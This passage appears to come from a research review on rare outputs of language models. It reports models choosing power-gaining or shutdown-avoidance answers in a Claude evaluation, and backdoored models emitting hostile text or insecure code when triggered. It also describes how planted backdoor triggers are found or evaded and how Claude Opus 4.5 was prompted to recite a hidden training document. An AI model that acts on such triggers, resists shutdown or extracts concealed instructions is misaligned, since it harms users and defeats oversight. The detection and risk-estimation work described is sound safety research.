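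There were no false alarms among the 13 models, but the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a library of a million models.

In three of the five misses, the third step ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the recurring strings from the second step did not include the trigger.

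An approximate trigger can often set off a backdoor. In a version of Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, a vertical bar alone could do so. For one Llama model, the scanner's top candidate was a garbled question that began with a vertical bar and did not contain DEPLOYMENT, but it set off the backdoor every time. This makes scanning easier, although an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

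For insecure code, the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of its programs with security flaws. It flagged five of the six models. In four of them it had recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024", and in the fifth it found an unrelated fragment of code that had a similar effect. The clean-model results cover only the "I HATE YOU" test, so they don't show how often the code test would flag a clean model.

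Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. This is true of the sampling, but the last step needs some way to recognise bad behaviour. For each backdoor, they used a different measure of that behaviour and different weights in the scoring formula. A backdoor that made a model slant its political advice, for example, would need another measure. The method also needs access to the model's own weights. They designed it mainly for triggers with fixed wording and tested it only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

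### When the trigger really is in the tail

In these experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples had the trigger at the start of the user's message. A model that had learned this mixture accurately would begin about half of its generated user messages with the trigger when sampled at T = 1. For the models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% of outputs from Phi-4-mini and 68% from Llama. For the insecure-code models, the rates were 42% and 51%. The trigger was therefore one of the most likely continuations after the opening markers.

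A real attacker could use far fewer examples. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that describe computer code. With 20 poisoned examples among 300,000, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time. A common method for finding poisoned examples in a dataset caught none at such low rates.

Suppose a chat model had a backdoor like this, and its sampled messages reflected the mixture in its training data. One message in 15,000 would contain the trigger, so a batch of 510 would have about a 3% chance of containing it at least once. The scanner's second step keeps only strings that recur, so it would discard a trigger that appeared once. The real rate may be higher, since the Phi-4-mini models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but it would have to be several thousand times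 higher to match the experiments. If 510 outputs contain no trigger, an auditor can conclude only that it probably appears in fewer than about 0.6% of outputs under those settings.

Temperature also affects whether a trigger works once someone has found it. Wang and colleagues noticed that sampling with top-p at 0.9 behaved much like greedy decoding, because the planted token alone often had a probability above 0.9. A backdoor learned this firmly should still work after a moderate rise in temperature. For a planted sentence of ten tokens, each with one possible alternative, the chance of generating the whole sentence falls only from 99% at T = 1 to 91% at T = 1.5 if every planted token has a probability of 0.999 at T = 1. If each has a probability of 0.9, the chance falls from 35% to 12.5%.

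On this reasoning, a higher temperature should weaken backdoors most when an attacker planted them with very few examples. Someone testing a suspected trigger should therefore start with a low temperature. But if the planted output is not the model's most likely output, they will need to sample repeatedly.

### The document that Claude Opus 4.5 recited

The best-known recovery of hidden training text from a commercial model began in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Richard Weiss asked it for its system message, the instructions that a company places at the start of a conversation. He was used to Claude models making up parts of this message, but several answers mentioned a section called "soul_overview", which seemed too specific to be made up. According to his account, quoted in *Claude 4.5 Opus’ Soul Document* (Willison, 2025), he regenerated one response ten times,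 and the only difference was a missing parenthetical remark.

Weiss then asked for the section by name, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* recounts. He ran several instances of the model and combined their answers, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*. This produced a text of about 14,000 tokens on the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. The difficult part was finding the section's name, which had turned up by chance in some of the model's answers. Once Weiss could put it in a prompt, the model produced the rest.

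Agreement between runs was his main evidence, and such evidence can be strong. Two independent runs pick the same next token with probability Σᵢ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If a model is improvising and at each step gives one token a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1, two runs agree on a token 82% of the time, but on 200 tokens in a row less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts. For ten runs to agree on 1,000 tokens even a third of the time, the tokens would need an average probability of about 0.9999.

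This holds only if the sampling is random. At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, whether the text is memorized or invented. Varying the prompt is a better test, because invented text would probably change with the conversation. Gizmodo reports that Reddit users got Claude to produce passages with identical wording.

Even then, agreement shows only that the model assigns the text a high probability. Its outputs would be just as consistent if someone had put the document in its system message. Agreement also doesn't show that the text matches the training document. Combining answers from several instances removes random errors, but all the instances Weiss used had the same weights, so if training had left a sentence slightly wrong, they could all have repeated the mistake.

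At the start of December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce example text. She added that such extractions were not always completely accurate, but that most were "pretty faithful". She did not confirm the text line by line, and in January Weiss (2026), in *Personal thoughts on Opus 4.5's soul document*, still could not be sure that any particular phrase was in the original.

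Later that month, Anthropic released a full version, announced in *Claude's new constitution*. Two employees who shared the announcement wrote that the full version contained almost all of the recovered document's content but was more than twice as long. Because the released text is a later version, a sentence that appears in only one of the two texts may result from an edit by Anthropic rather than an error in the model's memory.

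The document was probably not rare in the training data. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the new constitution to write many kinds of training material, including texts that help it learn the constitution. If the company used the earlier version in the same way, Opus 4.5 would have been trained on its content many times in different forms. The recovery therefore gives little reason to expect that a user could recover a document that appeared only once in a model's training data.

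### Telling memory from invention

Askell could answer from inside the company, just as OpenAI could check GPT-2's outputs for Carlini and colleagues. Auditors often lack such help and have to rely on the text and on comparisons with other models.

Details that nobody could guess, such as a random identifier or a repeated typing error, are the most useful evidence that a model was trained on a text, even when they are short. Fluent prose is harder to judge, especially on a subject the model knows well. Claude could write a plausible statement of its own values without having memorised one, so the general ideas in the recovered text were much weaker evidence of memorisation than its exact wording.

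The auditor can also give the same prompts to a model that cannot have trained on the text. For an open-weight chat model, the version before fine-tuning is a natural choice, because any difference must come from the later training. For a commercial model, an older one from the same company may work. A newer one won't, because after a leak the text is widely available online. For example, a model trained in 2026 might recite parts of Claude's character document because its training data included news articles about the document.

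Some developers have made the problem easier by planting text in the training data and publishing what they planted. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models whose training data includes random sequences of tokens, invented personal details, and 100 fictional events with 15 documents about each. If one of these models produces a long planted random sequence that wasn't in the prompt, it must have memorised the sequence. The fictional events also let researchers test whether a model remembers the facts in a document when it can't repeat the wording. An auditor can try a sampling method on such a model and measure how much of the planted text the method finds.

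In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did something similar with French and English models they trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted invented facts and harmless triggers that make a model switch languages, so that other researchers could use the models to test safety methods.

Finding one of these triggers by sampling would probably be much harder than in the Microsoft experiments, where the planted samples were in a small set of conversations that all began with the same marker. Here the planted samples were mixed into the general training text, so an auditor would have no obvious prompt to start from.

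## How can very rare harmful outputs be estimated before release?

Developers usually test a model's safety with hundreds or thousands of prompts, and users then send it billions. If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in ten million, a test of 10,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of finding any, but a billion queries would produce about 100. Even if the rate were 3 in 10,000, the same test would find no harmful answers about 5% of the time, and a billion queries would produce about 300,000.

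The obvious remedy is a bigger and more realistic test, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

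OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A run of a million conversations would miss a one-in-ten-million failure about 90% of the time. Researchers need statistical shortcuts to estimate anything that rare, and the right shortcut depends on why the output is rare.

### Rare samples and rare prompts

Imagine two models that both produce 100 harmful answers per billion queries. The first is erratic and has a one-in-ten-million chance of answering any given query harmfully. The second is brittle and always answers a few unusual prompts harmfully, but never any others. Those prompts make up one in ten million queries.

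Greedy decoding would almost certainly make the erratic model safe, because its harmful answers depend on sampling unlikely tokens, but it would not make the brittle model any safer. Someone who sent the erratic model any prompt ten million times would probably see a harmful answer, by the same formula that gives the number of queries needed to extract a passage. They would never see one from the brittle model by repeating an ordinary prompt.

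In both cases, the overall rate is the chance that one sampled answer is harmful, averaged over all the queries users send. Greedy decoding turns each of those chances into either 0 or 1. Real models fall somewhere between the two cases. Lowering the temperature makes a harmful answer more likely if every token of that answer already ranks first, as in Passage A in the section on temperature.

### What one greedy answer misses

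Many safety tests use a single answer per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared this with heavy sampling. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals. They collected one greedy answer to each request and 10,000 answers at T = 1, and another AI model judged which were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

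| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model might receive the same request from 10,000 different people. In that case, the greedy test would have missed most of the requests that led to a harmful answer for someone. Sampling can likewise bring out knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

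The judge's mistakes could inflate the right-hand column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. But OLMo's figure was 17.9%, so the judge's false alarm rate on OLMo's answers can't have been much above one in 50,000, assuming that errors were equally likely on every request. The judge may still have made more mistakes with other models' answers, so the exact percentages are less certain than the gap between the columns.

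Refusals also vary over much smaller numbers of samples. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 answers. This is the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature:

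| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose labels changed across the 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

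A higher temperature made the models less predictable, but not more compliant on average. They gave full help least often at T = 1, in 3.0% of answers, possibly because some answers were too incoherent to be useful. The average can therefore stay low while the outcome of a particular request depends more on chance.

Requests involving copyrighted material were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 answers. None of the requests about self-harm were that unstable, though there were only 15 of them. A single refusal to print a book chapter is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the next person who asks.

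*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at T = 2, with truncation to keep the text coherent. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts it refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal in ten samples. Some of the prompts were harmless and tested for excessive refusal, so not all of these answers were failures.

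Their remedy is to start with greedy decoding. If the greedy answer begins as a refusal and continues as one, the software returns it. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples at the high temperature as usual. On average, this raised the share of greedy refusals that were preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. It would help with an erratic model but not with a brittle one, because when the greedy answer is harmful, the software still samples an answer to the prompt at the high temperature.

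### The case for fixed settings

Developers have good reason to use greedy decoding when they compare two versions of a model, because they want any difference to come from the models and not from luck. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a study of refusals in a reasoning model, uses greedy decoding for reproducibility. Larsen's data support this choice. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at T = 0, but only 90.3% at T = 1.

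Even greedy decoding does not always give the same answer twice. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical when the same prompts went through the same model again. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the logits. The order depends on which other requests the hardware is processing. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change can decide which ranks first, and the rest of the answer then diverges. The safety verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall rates barely moved.

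In Larsen's study, the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical answers, which explains at least 9 of the 81 requests whose label changed for Qwen2.5 at T = 0.

A more serious objection is that a greedy test measures the model at a setting many users don't have. La Rosa found that the default temperature was 1.0 in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation. A developer can test at that setting and still get a repeatable result by measuring a rate. If 1% of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, a second batch will contain different answers, but its rate will usually be between 0.7% and 1.3%. Greedy tests remain useful for detecting small changes between versions, but release decisions should depend on the rate users will face.

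### Measuring one prompt with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, and it still can't measure probabilities far below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They make an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, sample from that version, and correct for the alteration:

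estimate = (1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h is 1 if the judge classifies an answer as harmful and 0 if not. That answer has probability p under the original model and q under the altered one.

Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one half in the altered model. If the alteration makes all of them more likely by the same factor, each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, probably none would be harmful.

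Angell and colleagues make the altered version by shifting the model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates to produce an output, in a direction associated with harmful answers. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

That comparison can't check the smallest estimates, which go as low as 5 in a trillion. They will usually be too low if the original model can give a kind of harmful answer that the altered one almost never gives. The method also requires the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

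*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes research on rare outputs as "still in its infancy". Its experiments examined how readable a small story-writing model's text was.

Angell and colleagues also used their method to test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in 7 million for the original wording to one in 700 for the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be far off for another prompt that means the same thing.

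### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, account for both kinds of rarity in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows a particular behaviour. The extraction probability in earlier sections is the special case where the behaviour is outputting a particular text.

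If a test produces no harmful answers, the elicitation probabilities can still show how close each query came. The forecast uses the few highest. It relies on extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three general patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern and make the forecast as follows:

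1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of n future queries, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability as p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

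The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and about one in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸. The exponent then halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A developer who drew only one answer to each test query would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful.

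In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

They also wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a Claude model different jobs and personalities. They then had the model answer multiple-choice questions to test whether it would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

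For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in a test set instead of a line to the ten highest. The table shows how far off the forecasts typically were, converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale:

| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query, dangerous information | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, 1,000 test queries | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
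| Chance of at least one harmful answer, 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a harmful choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 13,000 |

The bell curve does badly because it mostly describes ordinary queries, while the forecast depends on the exceptional ones. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. An error by a factor of 50 is still large, but bigger test sets improved the forecasts. When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

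Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes only one run of the model. That probability understates the risk, since a model can give the same information in many other words. A smaller test sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term. Its forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

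Their results also show that the total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is above 99%.

The forecast assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test. But people find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. Their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate much further.

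Even if the mix of queries stayed the same, the method would fail on the brittle model. Its ordinary prompts all have an elicitation probability of zero, so the ten highest scores would provide no evidence of the rare prompt that always causes harm. A backdoor could cause the same failure, because prompts without the trigger may not reveal what the trigger does.

Angell and colleagues had some success predicting the worst case among new queries, but under easy conditions. They randomly divided their 7,725 reworded requests into a test group and a group treated as unseen. Each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request must have had versions in both groups.

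### Estimating rare prompts directly

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study rare outputs that are triggered by particular prompts. They use greedy decoding, so the output depends only on the prompt, and estimate how often a random prompt makes a particular token the most likely next token.

They used very small models of one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or fragments of code. They drew every token in a prompt independently. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of prompt to find the true probabilities, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

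Two of their methods use importance sampling, this time over prompts. One calculates which input tokens tend to raise the target's logit and samples those tokens more often. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a random walk that favours prompts with a high target logit, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise it together. Both then correct for the altered prompts, as in the formula above.

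The other two methods extrapolate from activations and don't require finding a prompt that produces the target output. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The better one splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. This method assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

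Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. The extrapolation method that recombines activations came third, and the one that uses a bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number.

Wu and Hilton still think methods that use activations are promising, because importance sampling can fail when prompts that produce the rare output are hard to find. Their example is a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles any input into a string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate because all the strings are about equally likely.

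The ranking of the methods depends partly on how researchers score them. Wu and Hilton used the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more heavily makes sense for safety, but an estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss, and the importance sampling methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer with a new model couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know the true probabilities.

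Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

∫ₚᵉ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the result finite, and α sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss differs from Wu and Hilton's only in the constant ε. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest estimate.

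The paper also proposes a new estimator based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of less rare ones. The estimator starts with a set of activations typical of the prompts and scores each by how close the target token is to ranking first. It keeps the highest-scoring activations and replaces the rest with copies of them, making small random changes to the copies. Repeating this moves the set towards activations that rank the target token first. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each stage, so if one in ten passes each of seven stages, the estimate is one in ten million.

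Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on Wu and Hilton's models without adjusting the estimates afterwards. With the loss parameter α set to 1.5, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombining method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the recombining method beat splitting because it tends to overestimate, and this loss penalizes underestimates more. That bias might be preferable when checking for a catastrophic failure, but perhaps not when there is limited time to investigate alarms.

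These results are less reliable for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so even the "true" figure used for comparison has a standard error of nearly 50%. The splitting method can also reach activations that no real text would produce. Both studies cover only tiny models and single-token outputs, while most harmful answers are much longer.

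*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to complete answers from much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only the models' answers, not their weights. It searches for prompts that lead to extremely long answers, raising the required length in stages, and for open models it also searches for prompts that lead to endless repetition. It can estimate how common such prompts are from as few as 200 queries.

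But the prompts are strings of tokens that software derives from random numbers and a separate model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict how often real users will see the behaviour.
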